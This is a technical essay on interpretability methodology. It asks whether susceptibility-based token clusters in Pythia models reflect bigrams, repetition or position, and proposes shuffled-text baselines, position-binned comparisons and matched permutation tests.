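None of the published checks on the clusters conditions on bigrams. Gordon and colleagues' preprint contains no comparison between tokens that share both $y$ and the token before it. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version reports the same 510 clusters and the same autoencoder comparison, and mentions no further control.

Ji and colleagues later tested a related measurement against a known mechanism. They first used interventions to identify the components of Pythia-1B that match brackets, then estimated how tightly the loss constrains the weights of each of the model's 144 components. In the fully trained model, these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the effects of removing each component individually. The correlation fell to 0.16 for brackets in natural text, where they had not identified the circuit. Their study does not resolve the bigram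 question because they did not group tokens, but it suggests that a link between loss geometry and mechanism found in artificial text may be weaker in ordinary text.

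## What do shuffled-data baselines keep and destroy?

The published checks changed the sampler, the starting weights or the size of the model, but all measured responses to real text. Changing the text would test the n-gram explanation more directly. If a group still forms on text that has the same token pairs as real text but no other order, then token pairs are enough to produce it. But each way of scrambling text keeps some patterns it was meant to remove, or removes some it was meant to keep.

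### Ways to scramble a text

The crudest method shuffles the tokens within each context at random. This keeps each token's count, but adjacent pairs survive only by chance. If $u$ occurs $m$ times and $v$ occurs $n$ times among $N$ tokens, $v$ will directly follow $u$ in $mn/N$ places on average. For two tokens that each occur three times in a context of 1,024, that is 0.009 places. However, a shuffled legal opinion keeps its legal vocabulary, so a model might still recognise the type of document.

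Another method is to count every pair of adjacent tokens in a large corpus, then generate text by drawing each token according to how often it follows the previous one. Belrose and colleagues used such text to track what Pythia models learn. Its pair frequencies match the corpus on average, but not necessarily in any given passage. The text also drifts between subjects, because newlines and words like "the" occur in every kind of document. Using a separate table of counts for each source would keep text generated from legal documents on legal subjects.

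To keep the pairs of a particular text exactly, one can use an algorithm that Stephen Altschul and Bruce Erickson published in 1985 for DNA sequences. Picture each distinct token as a point and each adjacent pair as an arrow from one point to the next. The text is then a walk that uses every arrow exactly once, which mathematicians call an Eulerian path. Any other such walk from the same starting point gives a text with the same pairs. The algorithm picks one at random:

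1. For each token, list the tokens that follow it in the text.
2. For each token except the one that ends the text, choose one entry from its list at random as its last exit.
3. Check that following the last exits leads from every token to the one that ends the text. If not, choose again.
4. Put the other entries of each list in random order, with the last exit at the end.
5. Start at the first token of the text and take the exits in order.

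Without the check in step 3, the walk could reach a dead end with some arrows still unused.

The letters in a b a c a b can be arranged in 60 distinct orders, but only two have the same adjacent pairs, with the same counts. In the string, "a" is followed twice by "b" and once by "c", while "b" and "c" are followed only by "a". The string ends in "b", so the last "a" must be followed by "b", because a "c" would lead to another "a". The first two "a"s can be followed by "b" and then "c", which gives the original string, or by "c" and then "b", which gives a c a b a b.

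| | a b a c a b | a c a b a b |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | ab (twice), ba, ac, ca | ab (twice), ba, ac, ca |
| Triples | aba, bac, aca, cab | aba, bab, aca, cab |

The pairs are identical, but the triple "bac" has disappeared and "bab" has taken its place.

A 2008 program called uShuffle extends this to runs of $k$ tokens. Each point becomes a run of $k-1$ tokens, and each arrow a run of $k$. With $k=3$, the example string can't change if its first pair stays in place, because each of its pairs leads to only one other pair.

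In a real context, a shuffle that keeps triples can rearrange the text only where a pair of tokens recurs, and a shuffle that keeps runs of five needs a recurring run of four. Such repeats are scarce in a thousand tokens of ordinary prose, so the shuffled text would be mostly the original. If each token in a stretch occurs only once in the text, even a shuffle that keeps pairs ($k=2$) moves that stretch as a block. The shuffled text therefore contains real phrases longer than two tokens, and a token group that survives the shuffle might depend on them.

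The remaining method changes only the distant context. It keeps the token $y$ and the $m$ tokens before it, and replaces everything earlier with an equally long stretch of another document. The position of $y$ stays the same, the text just before it is real, and there is only one unnatural join. With $m=1$, only $y$ and the token before it are kept. Raising $m$ step by step shows how far back the group depends on context.

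### The induction trap

The exact pair-preserving algorithm keeps the repeats in a context as well as its bigrams. In the worked example, "ab" occurs twice both before and after the shuffle. If a researcher shuffles each context this way and the induction tokens still form a group, the group could therefore rest on either the bigrams or the repeats.

The definition of an induction pattern allows any text, or none, between the two copies of a pair. If an uncommon pair of different tokens occurs four times in a context, three of those occurrences count as induction. The shuffle keeps all four occurrences, so three still count. An induction head can work on the shuffled text much as it does on the original, so the group's survival is not evidence against induction.

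Sampling from a corpus-wide table of pairs removes most of the repeats. If $u$ makes up one token in 10,000 and $v$ follows it 5% of the time (the most the definition allows), the pair has about a 1 in 76,000 chance of occurring twice or more in a sampled context of 1,024 tokens. A real document about the right subject might contain it ten times. Some repeats remain for more common tokens. If $u$ makes up one token in 100, the chance rises to about 9%.

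The two kinds of text differ in vocabulary as well as repetition, because the shuffled context keeps its document's words and the sampled one does not, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. A better approach is to join 1,000 contexts from the same source, shuffle them as one long text with the exact algorithm, and cut the result back into contexts. The pair counts stay the same except at the cuts, but two copies of a rare pair have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending up in the same context. This also breaks up more of the longer phrases, since few tokens occur only once in a million-token text.

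This text still lacks the vocabulary of a single document. Editing real contexts could preserve it. One edit would replace only the earlier copy of the pair, and a control edit would replace an unrelated stretch of the same length at a similar distance. If induction matters, the first edit should move the token's vector more than the control edit does.

### Shuffled text and a fixed model

The simplest experiment is to run a normally trained model on altered text. A susceptibility depends on text through two losses. The overall loss $L$ guides the sampler and defines the head's observable, and $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on the token of interest. Only $\ell_{xy}$ should be computed on the altered text. The estimator that Baker and colleagues use already allows this, because it computes $L$ on pretraining text no matter which token it measures.

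If $L$ were also computed on shuffled text, the trained weights would no longer be near a minimum. The sampler would move towards weights that predict shuffled text better, in effect retraining the model during the measurement. Any resulting groups would be weak evidence about the original model.

Baker and colleagues prove that a head's response to mixing in a distribution of text is the average of its susceptibilities for the tokens of that text. With $L$ on real text, the average over a shuffled corpus is therefore the head's response to slightly contaminating the training data with shuffled text. Unlike the average over real text, it need not be zero. Baker and colleagues also warn against reading much into the relative sizes of responses to different changes in the data, because a distribution further from the original can give larger responses. Shuffled text is very far from real text,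 so a vector's direction is a safer guide than its length.

The model's unfamiliarity with shuffled text is a more serious problem. Most tokens in a permuted context are surprising, and surprise can lengthen a token's vector enough to move it out of its group. Heads may also attend to different places in text unlike the training data. So if a group disappears on shuffled text, the cause could be the missing context or the strangeness of the input. A group that survives is easier to interpret, because it can't depend on any of the patterns that the shuffle removed.

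A token group can survive in bigram text even if the model isn't just looking up token pairs. Belrose and colleagues found that later Pythia checkpoints learn the statistics of bigram text in context.

Comparing the group with other uses of the same token reduces the effect of strangeness. Let $g$ be the average vector of the group's members on real text, and $b$ the average vector of tokens outside the group with the same mix of $y$. Let $g'$ and $b'$ be the averages for the corresponding tokens in the altered text. The retained share is

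$$r = \frac{(g'-b')\cdot(g-b)}{\lVert g-b\rVert^2}$$

If the strangeness of the text shifts both averages equally, the shift cancels. Suppose the average for brackets in function calls is 2 units from the average for other brackets on real text. If the averages are 1.8 units apart in the same direction when only the preceding token is real, $r$ is 0.9, and the preceding token is enough to produce 90% of the separation. Sampling error inflates the squared length in the denominator of $r$, so each product should combine estimates from independent sets of chains.

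### Training on shuffled text

Training a new model on altered text tests whether a model could develop the group without ever seeing the wider context. In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) used a different sort of model, RoBERTa, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. They trained some versions on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia with the words of each sentence in random order. For others, they kept runs of two, three or four words together. For a cruder baseline, they drew words independently according to their frequency.

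They then trained each model further on ordinary text for standard language tasks. On the tasks scored by accuracy, the model trained on fully shuffled sentences was on average 3.3 points behind the normal one. The model trained on shuffled runs of four words was 1.3 points behind, and the model trained on independent words was 18 points behind. Sinha and colleagues conclude that statistics about which words occur together largely explain the success of this kind of pretraining.

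But their other tests show that the models pretrained on shuffled text had missed a great deal. When they shuffled the text for the further training as well, accuracy fell noticeably on most tasks, so the models had been learning word order at that stage. They also tested the pretrained models directly by having them choose between singular and plural verbs in sentences with a distracting noun. The normal model was right 91% of the time and the fully shuffled one 59%, where guessing would give 50%. A baseline that nearly matches the real model on one measure can therefore be far behind on another.

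Their shuffles also break many of the original n-grams. The algorithm joins random runs of $n$ words and then permutes the runs, which breaks the word pair at every boundary between runs. With runs of two words, at most about half the original pairs survive, and with runs of four, about three quarters. None of these texts keeps the original bigram statistics, so they can't serve as a bigram baseline for susceptibilities.

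The most relevant reply to this work is *Word Order Does Matter and Shuffled Language Models Know It* (2022), by Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues. They found that the shuffled models still had information about the original word order, partly because the text was shuffled before words were split into tokens, so the pieces of each word stayed in order. Some information remained even when they shuffled the tokens, because a sentence's length is related to the frequencies of its words. They also found that many tasks outside the original set do need word order. The practical lesson for susceptibilities is to tokenise before shuffling.

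A new model may also fail to learn the altered text. Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on strings from randomly generated n-gram models in *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*. When the probabilities were arbitrary, simple counting did better than the transformers. With 16 symbols and $n=6$, the average divergence from the true distribution was 50 for counting and 86 for transformers. When the probabilities came from shared features of the symbols, the transformers' divergence fell to 3.7, about the same as counting's on those strings.

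Real language has a lot of this shared structure, but rare pairs could still be hard to learn. A missing group therefore means little unless the new model's loss on bigram text is close to the table's entropy.

### Changing the training data to change the groups

*Patterning* reports the closest experiments so far on susceptibilities themselves. In the small attention-only model, the second principal component of the susceptibility vectors is negative for induction patterns. The researchers measured this component for a large sample of the training tokens and used it to weight each token's loss. Tokens with values below −2 got a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the setting. Tokens with values above 0 kept a weight of 1, and the weights changed gradually in between. They trained four models with each setting.

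With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form, and the average susceptibilities of induction patterns were about a tenth of their normal size. With weights of 2 and 4, the heads formed earlier than with normal weights. Models with normal weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. In the first model of each setting, the second component accounted for 0.98% of the variance with a weight of 0 and 2.96% with normal weights.

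This is much better evidence than a match in timing, because the researchers changed the data and the circuit changed as they had predicted. It also suggests that the induction group depends on repetition. The text stayed intact, and in their published example the most negative values are on rare biological terms from their second appearance onwards. A weight of 0 would therefore have removed the training signal mainly from repeats and kept it for first occurrences.

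However, the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of repetition from that of rare pairs, because removing the training signal from repeats of a rare pair also reduces training on the pair itself. A fair control would give a weight of 0 to the same number of first occurrences of uncommon pairs, but none of the four settings does this. Susceptibilities also changed somewhat for word parts, word endings, numbers and left brackets, not only for induction.

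The researchers also edited the training text by hand. When they replaced each run of spaces with a single space, the fin of blank-space tokens in the original plot spread out and merged into the rest of the plot. They then tried to create a fin by giving each closing brace a 50% chance of becoming a run of 1 to 50 braces, with every length equally likely. The model trained on this text developed a new fin, with braces ordered along it by how many other braces came just before them.

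A table of pairs can't explain that order, because nearly all the braces in a run have the same $y$ and the same preceding token. The number of braces so far does help predict what comes next. After 10 braces in an inserted run, the chance that the run ends there is 1 in 41, and after 49 it is 1 in 2. The model could be counting braces, or it could be responding to the fraction of recent text that is braces, which would also change steadily along the run.

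### A protocol for token groups

A full test of the published groups could combine these methods:

1. Divide the documents into two halves. Find the groups in one half and use the other for all later steps.
2. Tokenise the text, and then make the altered versions: permuted contexts, text sampled from a separate bigram table for each source, and exact pair-preserving shuffles of single contexts and of 1,000 contexts together. Also make versions that keep the last 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 tokens before $y$. Leave the marker at the start of each document in place.
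3. Draw the weights with the sampling loss on real text, and use the same draws for every version.
4. Rescale every version with the column means and standard deviations from real text, and then centre the rows. Rescaling each version by its own standard deviations would hide a general drop in response.
5. Calculate the retained share $r$ for each group and each version. In shuffled or sampled text, match tokens by their pairs. In permuted text, match them by $y$ and compare them with the average token.
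6. Run unaltered text through the same code and confirm that $r$ is close to 1. Report the average loss on every version.
7. Train a new model on the bigram text, with its sampling loss on that text as well, and look for the same groups.

The different accounts of a group then lead to different predictions:

| What the group depends on | Permuted context | Bigram text | Exact shuffle of one context | Only the last $m$ tokens kept |
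|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token itself | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives for every $m$ |
| The pair | Mostly lost | Survives | Survives | Survives from $m=1$ |
| A run of four tokens | Lost | Mostly lost | Partly survives | Survives from $m=3$ |
| A repeated pair | Mostly lost | Mostly lost | Survives | Survives once $m$ covers the earlier copy |
| The type of document | Partly survives | Partly survives | Mostly survives | Survives if the new text is of the same type |
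| One earlier cue, such as an opening tag | Mostly lost | Mostly lost | Partly survives | Survives once $m$ covers the cue |

The shuffle of 1,000 contexts should give the same results as the bigram text. If they differ, phrases that survived the shuffle are a likely reason. In the newly trained model, only groups that depend on the token or the token pair should form. If a group is an artefact of response strength, its members should join or leave it as their loss changes, regardless of which patterns the text keeps.

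For example, cluster C465 contains newlines in court opinions. If the cluster consists of newlines after ordinary words, it should survive with $m=1$. If the model tracks line length, the cluster should weaken with $m=1$ and recover once the real text covers a whole line, which might take 15 or 20 tokens.

Gordon and colleagues, Baker and colleagues and *Patterning* report no shuffled-text baseline of this kind. The test would be feasible for small models. According to *Patterning*, measuring one checkpoint of the small model takes about 40 million forward passes, or three times the compute used to train it, and each altered version would need about the same amount.

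## Is a group about position in the sequence or about what came before?

Replacing a token's distant context with text from another document doesn't change the token's position. A group that remains after the replacement could therefore depend on the nearby text or on position. Position is hard to rule out because a token late in a sequence usually has more text before it.

### Four kinds of position

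"Position" can mean any of the following:

- the token's slot, counted from the start of the context window
- its distance from the start of the document
- its distance from the last newline
- the amount of usable context, meaning earlier text that helps to predict it

A token's positions in the window, in its document and in its line can differ widely. Suppose a window contains the end of one email and the start of another. A word in slot 600 might be 40 tokens into the second email and 3 tokens into its line. The first email fills most of the window but probably helps little in predicting the word.

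The models also encode position differently. The small attention-only model has a learned vector for each slot, so it receives the slot directly. Pythia models use rotary embeddings, which rotate each vector in an attention head's comparison by an angle proportional to its token's slot, so position affects the comparison only through the distance between the two tokens. If every slot number rose by 500 for the same text, Pythia's predictions would not change. Pythia can still estimate the slot from the amount of text before it. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token 1% of it in a context of 100 tokens, and 0.1% in a context of 1,000. Any effect of the slot in Pythia must therefore come from the preceding tokens.

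### Why loss falls along the sequence

Text generated from an n-gram table can show how position and context become linked, because the same table generates every token. A model that had already learned the table would predict about equally well at every position. Belrose and colleagues measured Pythia-12B's loss at each position in such text, using six checkpoints. Early in training, the loss was the same at every position. At later checkpoints, it fell over the course of the sequence, a sign of in-context learning. This began by step 1,000 for unigram text and after step 8,000 for bigram text.

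At the later checkpoints, the loss also rose briefly at the start of each sequence. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to the first token or two looking just like real text, so the model's usual predictions still work there.

Once a model learns to use context, position 900 differs from position 10 because more text precedes it, even if the model does not use position itself. A lower loss does not by itself change a susceptibility, but a prediction that draws on earlier text can depend on different heads from one that cannot. Position effects should therefore be weakest at early checkpoints, and a group that appears later in training could reflect either position or context.

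### The first token of a document

At least eight of the 510 clusters that Gordon and colleagues found in Pythia-14M consist of tokens that come directly after the end-of-text marker, which separates documents. One contains capitalised words such as "The" and "This" (C225), and others contain the "Q" that opens Stack Exchange questions (C165), newlines (C477) and punctuation (C452).

If the marker is the first token in the window, it is the only context the model has for predicting the next token. Every "The" that immediately follows it must therefore have the same susceptibility vector, however sophisticated the model is. About half of an attention head's weights determine how it divides its attention between tokens. When only one token is available, that token gets all the attention, so those weights have no effect on the prediction. This could give first tokens similar susceptibility vectors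 regardless of which words they are.

But the marker does not always come first in the window or show where a document starts. In one published example, the text after it begins "ISK OF RETAIL OPERATIONS", apparently cut from "RISK". In another, it separates the end of a medical text from a new document that begins "Urinary". Few documents open with a comma or a full stop, so C452 probably contains many windows that start partway through a text.

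This variation makes a test possible, because the same token can follow a marker in the first slot or a marker hundreds of tokens into the window. If the two occurrences have the same vector, the marker is enough to explain the group, and neither the slot nor the previous document matters. If they differ, the previous document is an obvious possible explanation. For example, a Stack Exchange post makes another "Q" more likely.

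### Indentation

Several clusters contain indentation of a particular width: 4 spaces (C106), 6 (C416), 8 (C17), 16 (C208) and 24 (C206 and C482). Token identity could separate these widths without the model measuring how far each line is indented, because Pythia's tokenizer has a separate token for each run of up to 24 spaces. These tokens also tend to come directly after a newline, so their distance from it would not usually distinguish them.

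C206 and C482 cannot differ in this way, because both consist of the 24-space token in tables from scientific articles. They may differ in the preceding token. Indentation of more than 24 spaces needs a second token, so one cluster might contain mostly first tokens and the other mostly second tokens. Checking the token before each member would settle this.

A better test of context would compare tokens of a single width. Code often repeats the indentation of the previous line, so an 8-space token is easier to predict after a line indented by 8 spaces than after one indented by 4. If the vectors differ between these cases, the model is using something further back than the newline. Distance from the last newline matters more for C465, the line breaks in court opinions, because a model that tracked line length would be computing that distance.

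### What orders the spacing fin?

The small model's tokenizer often gives each space its own token, so a long gap in a table or a line of code can fill much of the context window. Wang and colleagues plotted about 42,000 blank-space tokens, with up to 665 blanks directly before a token. This number generally rises along the fin. They suggest that the mechanism that counts blanks and produces this order may be spread across many attention heads.

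The fin makes up a small part of the response and is not visible in a plot of the first three principal components, where its tokens sit in a dense clump. Wang and colleagues infer that later components, which together hold 1.6% of the variance, separate it. They also averaged the susceptibilities of tokens preceded by at least a minimum number of blanks, and found that the averages shift as the minimum rises to 80. This supports the ordering without relying on UMAP. But the trend will look smoother than it is because the sets overlap: a token with 80 blanks before it also counts towards the average for "at least 10".

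Position in the window explains little of this order. A token with 665 blanks before it can't be in the first 665 positions, so tokens at the extreme edge of the fin must come late in the window. This restriction hardly matters for shorter runs. If runs were spread evenly over the window, tokens with 20 blanks before them would have an average position of about 522, and those with 50 would average about 537. That difference of 15 positions is much smaller than the spread of several hundred within each set.

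Distance from the last newline is a more serious alternative, because in the indentation of a line of code it equals the number of spaces so far. The share of the context that is blank is another alternative. An attention head that averages over earlier tokens would respond more strongly as a run of spaces grew, without counting the spaces.

Repeated-token prediction could also be involved. If the model predicts another space after a space, that would separate runs from ordinary single spaces, but it would not by itself order the tokens within a run. The order could arise if the model gives the next space a higher probability as the run continues. The response to each space would then shrink and its vector would move towards the point for a token whose loss never changes, so position along the fin would reflect how far the response had shrunk. Plotting distance along the fin against the probability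 the model gave each space would test this.

Counting blanks might not help the model much. Wang and colleagues report that the frequency of runs of blanks falls roughly exponentially with their length. If it fell exactly exponentially, another blank would be as likely after 5 blanks as after 50, so the count alone would be useless. Combined with earlier lines, the count would be useful, for example to end an indentation at the same width as the line above.

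Three edits could separate the remaining explanations. Each compares the vector of the last space in a run before and after the edit:

| What orders the fin | Move a run of 20 from after 30 tokens of text to after 500 | Replace one space in a run of 40 with a letter, so that 5 spaces follow it | Move the last newline further back, with the slot unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of blanks in the run | No change | Large change | No change |
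| Share of the context that is blank | Large change | Little change | Little change |
| Slot | Large change | No change | No change |
| Distance from the last newline | No change | No change | Large change |

In the first edit, blanks fall from 40% of the context to about 4%, but their number stays at 20. The letter in the second edit is unusual, so a fair comparison would also put a letter just before an intact run.

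The artificial fin of closing braces in *Patterning* makes the slot and the newline less likely explanations, because the researchers inserted runs of braces wherever a closing brace occurred. Wang and colleagues concede that they can't fully explain how the structure works and that the tokenizer probably makes the fin more prominent. All four versions of the model develop a fin, but in two it does not separate from the main body during training, and the researchers do not know why.

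### When position hides a skill

In the fin, position might be mistaken for a skill. Differences between positions can also be so large that a real skill does not show up in the groups. For example, in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to add two three-digit numbers, and tracked its loss on 5,000 output digits from 1,250 sums.

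Each answer has four digits, so every output token has a known position (thousands, hundreds, tens or ones). Some digits also depend on a carry. In 457 + 268 = 0725, the ones add up to 15, which carries a 1 into the tens. With that carry, the tens add up to 12, which carries a 1 into the hundreds.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first grouped the tokens by their loss curves over training. The groups largely matched digit position, but not whether a token needed a carry. The highest proportion of tokens needing a carry in any group was 51.4%. That is close to what grouping by position alone would give, since with random digits a carry reaches the tens 45% of the time and the hundreds 49.5%.

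Position dominates because it determines how many values a digit can take. The thousands digit can only be 0 or 1, so guessing uniformly between them gives a loss of about 0.69. For a digit with ten equally likely values, the loss is 2.30. A carry changes which digit is correct but leaves ten possible answers. The loss curves for different positions are therefore far apart from early in training, while the curves with and without a carry are close together.

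The researchers then split each change in loss according to the direction in which the weights had moved. If $w_t$ is the model's weights at checkpoint $t$ and $b$ is a direction of unit length, the contribution of that direction to the change in a token's loss is roughly

$$\langle b, \nabla \ell_{xy}(w_t)\rangle\,\langle b, w_{t+1}-w_t\rangle$$

The first factor is how steeply the token's loss changes along $b$, and the second is how far the weights moved along it. The full method, POLCA, adds a correction for curvature. Summing the contributions over training gives each token a loss curve for each direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues used 50 directions, chosen because the overall loss curved most sharply along them at successive checkpoints, and grouped the tokens separately for each one.

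The first direction picked out the thousands digit. The second produced a group in which 90% of the tokens needed a carry, and the best group from any direction reached 97.3%. The training history contained the information about carrying, but adding the directions together hid it.

Luck is unlikely to explain the high score, even though fifty directions give more chances of one than a single set of loss curves. Every group had at least 150 tokens, and the proportion of carries in a random group of that size would typically vary by about 4 percentage points. The method also discards tokens whose loss rises along a direction, on average nearly half of them, and this filter may account for some of the sorting. With random directions, the best group still had 90.2% carries, so the exact choice of directions mattered less than one might expect.

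Susceptibilities are split by head, which makes them more like the POLCA curves than the raw loss curves. But the clustering procedure for Pythia-14M combines all the heads into one distance and gives each token at most one cluster. If position affects many heads, it could outweigh a skill that affects only a few. A missing cluster is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the corresponding skill. Clustering on small sets of heads, or separately within each range of positions, might reveal the skill.

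Kangaslahti and colleagues also applied their method to a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They found only one simple pattern in the raw loss curves, the later parts of nouns that the tokenizer had split. Along individual directions, they found groups for several grammatical constructions, such as "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause. However, the automatic labels used only the parts of speech of the token and the three tokens before it, so they cannot show whether a group depends on anything beyond a short n-gram.

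### Testing position directly

The cheapest check requires no new measurements. For each cluster, plot the slots of its members alongside the slots of other occurrences of the same tokens. If slots from 1 to 1,023 were equally likely, the average would be 512, and the average for 976 randomly chosen tokens would typically miss this by about 9. A cluster whose members were 100 slots later than that would need an explanation. (The expected error is somewhat larger when many tokens come from the same document.)

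The next step is to compare tokens within position bins. The bins should be narrow at the start and wider later (1–16, 17–32, 33–64 and so on), because ten more tokens of context matter more at position 10 than at position 900. If function-call brackets differ from other brackets within every bin, position cannot explain the difference. If they differ only in the later bins, the model may need more context to recognise a function call. Matching on both position and n-grams would be stricter.

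Subtracting the average vector at each position before clustering would be simpler, but it could remove too much. Some of the average difference between early and late positions comes from how the model uses context, which is what the groups are supposed to reveal.

Experiments can separate the effect of position from that of the preceding text more cleanly. One experiment would take the last 32 tokens before $y$ and put them after 50, 200 or 800 tokens of other text. Each offset needs many filler texts, because with only one, a change in the vector could come from that text's content. If the vectors vary no more between offsets than between fillers at the same offset, position has little effect. Comparing the fillers with the passage's real earlier text at the same offset would then show whether the content of that earlier text matters.

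In the small model, researchers could also change the slot without adding text, by giving a passage the position vectors for slots 500 onwards. That model's training windows never started at slot 500, so a small change in its response would be hard to interpret. In Pythia the same edit should have no effect, so it would be a useful check on the code.

Finally, an end-of-text marker between the filler and the passage would help separate the effect of the slot from that of usable context. Text before a marker usually has little to do with the text after it, so the passage would have a high slot number but little usable context. If the passage's vectors matched the vectors it has near the start of a window, and differed from the vectors it has after its real earlier text, then usable context would explain the group better than the slot does.

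## How can matched controls measure what n-grams and position leave unexplained?

Matched controls test the same confounds without altering the text. If two tokens in context share a bigram, appear at about the same position and come from the same kind of document, none of those properties can explain a difference between their vectors. Researchers can use such comparisons to estimate how much of the variation among all the vectors comes from these confounds, and then to test individual groups.

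### Dividing up the variance

After we subtract the mean from every vector, the vectors' variance is their average squared length. We want to divide this variance among the token $y$, the preceding token, position and source, sampling noise, and a remainder.

Averaging the vectors for each bigram and measuring how much of the variance those averages account for would overstate how much bigrams explain. Many bigrams occur only once in a sample, and the average for such a bigram is just its one vector. The bigram would therefore seem to explain that vector completely, including its noise.

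Taking dot products of pairs of vectors avoids this problem. This method measures every token in context twice, with two independent sets of chains, to get vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$. Each pair consists of a randomly chosen occurrence $a$ and another occurrence $b$ of the same bigram in a different document. The average of $v_1(a)\cdot v_2(b)$ over many pairs estimates the variance that the bigram explains, because whatever $a$ and $b$ do not share averages out to zero. The two vectors must come from different sets of chains, because tokens measured on the same draws can have similar errors.

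Here is an example with invented numbers:

| What $a$ and $b$ share | Average product | Increase | What the increase measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token $y$ | 3.0 | 3.0 | Token |
| Also the preceding token | 5.2 | 2.2 | Bigram, given the token |
| Also the position bin and source | 6.1 | 0.9 | Position and source |
| Everything ($a$ and $b$ are the same occurrence) | 8.0 | 1.9 | Remainder |
| Everything, including the set of chains | 10.0 | 2.0 | Sampling noise |

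The reproducible part is 8 out of a total of 10. The confounds explain 6.1 of that 8 (76%), leaving 1.9. This remainder includes any effects of the token two places back, the type of document within a source, and anything more complex. Adding a row for pairs that also share the token two places back would show how much of the remainder a trigram could explain.

The order of the rows affects the result. Source partly determines which bigrams occur, so it would appear to explain more if it came before the bigram. Running the calculation in both orders gives a range. Every row should also use the same occurrences, those with at least one partner in the strictest category. This leaves out rare bigrams, so the result describes common ones.

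A group can be distinctive even when the remainder is small. The average cluster in Pythia-14M has 976 of the 780,000 tokens. If every token in it were 2 units away from other occurrences of the same bigram, that would add only about 0.005 to the remainder, so each group needs its own test.

### Comparing like with like

A researcher might suspect that the model handles "the" after "to" differently inside quotation marks. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example gives each vector a single score, how far it lies along the direction that separates quoted from unquoted occurrences in other documents. The scores below are invented.

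Comparing plain averages could be misleading. Suppose the average score is 6 in court opinions and 2 in emails, with or without quotation marks. If 80% of the quoted occurrences come from court opinions but only 20% of the others do, the quoted occurrences average 5.2 and the others 2.8, even though quotation marks make no difference.

Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, describe a well-known way to control for categorical confounds. The analyst groups data points with identical confound values into strata, then shuffles the labels within each stratum. If quotation marks make no difference once the confounds are fixed, the shuffled labels are as likely as the real ones. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines a local permutation test this way.

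Here each stratum has two occurrences inside quotation marks and two outside:

| Source and position | Scores inside | Scores outside |
|---|---|---|
| Court opinions, 129–256 | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Court opinions, 257–512 | 6, 8 | 5, 7 |
| Hacker News, 257–512 | 5, 6 | 2, 3 |

There are 6 ways to choose which two scores in a stratum get the label "inside", so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 arrangements in all. The real inside scores add up to 32. Only 3 of the 216 arrangements, including the real one, give a total of 32 or more, so the p-value is 3/216, or 0.014. With more data there are too many arrangements to list, so the researcher would draw $M$ of them at random and calculate

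$$p = \frac{1+\#\{\text{shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels}\}}{1+M}$$

Three precautions matter for susceptibilities:

- Each document should contribute at most one occurrence, because these tests assume independent data and a single long quotation could supply dozens.
- The test should leave out occurrences just after the opening mark, where a short n-gram would include the mark itself.
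- The researcher should repeat the test with fresh chains. Quoted tokens might share a sampling error that shuffling would not reveal, but its direction would change at random from one set of chains to the next.

Tokens have to be matched on position within bins, because exact matches are scarce. Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, analyse the trade-off in bin width. Wide bins leave differences in position within each bin, which can cause false positives, while narrow bins contain too few tokens to detect a real difference. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, prove that even bins of two tokens lose at most a constant amount of power if the distributions change smoothly with the confound. The analyst may look at the confounds when choosing the bins, but not at the labels or the measurements.

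Bins of two suit common properties better than rare ones. If one occurrence in 20 is inside quotation marks, only about 10% of pairs contain one occurrence inside and one outside, and swapping the labels in the other pairs changes nothing. Larger bins would waste less of the data.

### Defining a group without its vectors

Whether a phrase is inside quotation marks depends only on the text, but membership of a published cluster depends on the susceptibility vectors. Cluster members will therefore differ from non-members even if the boundary between them is arbitrary. For example, splitting a bell curve at its middle gives two halves whose averages are 1.6 standard deviations apart. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) calls this a form of "double dipping", because the same data are used to form the hypothesis and to test it.

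Setting aside half of the documents does not solve the problem by itself. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) reports that false positives remain extremely common even when one data set defines the groups and another tests them. The new data points still have to be assigned to groups, and assigning them by their vectors divides them along the same arbitrary boundary.

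Gao and colleagues calculate p-values that account for how the clustering chose the groups. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) describes an extension to k-means, another common clustering method, and this extension accounts for every step of the algorithm. Neither method applies directly to the published clusters, which come from a PageRank search with random starting points.

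A simpler solution is to turn each group into a rule about the text. Researchers would find the groups in one half of the documents and write a rule for each, such as "an opening bracket after the name of a function". They would then apply the rules to the other half without looking at the vectors. If the function is named $p$, a good control for this rule would be an opening bracket after a $p$ that stands for a number, as in $p(q+1)$.

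The rules have to be precise enough for two people, or a program, to apply them the same way. The descriptions that Claude wrote for the 510 clusters are a starting point, but phrases like "in diverse contexts" are too vague. The rules also have to be accurate, because if a rule describes its group badly, the test may find no difference even though the group is real.

### When no match exists

If every "on" after "based" falls in one cluster, no occurrence of the bigram is left outside it to serve as a control. We then can't tell from the data whether the cluster reflects only the bigram or something that always comes with it. The right verdict is "indistinguishable", rather than "explained by bigrams" or "evidence of something richer".

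Often only some of a cluster's members have matching controls. If 300 of 976 members have a control with the same bigram, position bin and source, the result applies only to those 300, and the report should give that number. The matched members may well be unusual, since their bigrams also occur outside the cluster.

Some tokens lack matches only because the sample is small. With 60,000 tokens from each source, a bigram that makes up one token in 10,000 would occur about six times per source. Splitting those six across position bins leaves hardly any matches in each bin. The Pile contains far more text, and a search engine can find more occurrences of the bigram there.

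If the researchers saved the sampler's weight draws, they can measure susceptibilities for the new contexts by running the model on them at each draw. With 32 components and 400 draws each, this takes about 12,800 passes per context, which is feasible for a model as small as Pythia-14M.

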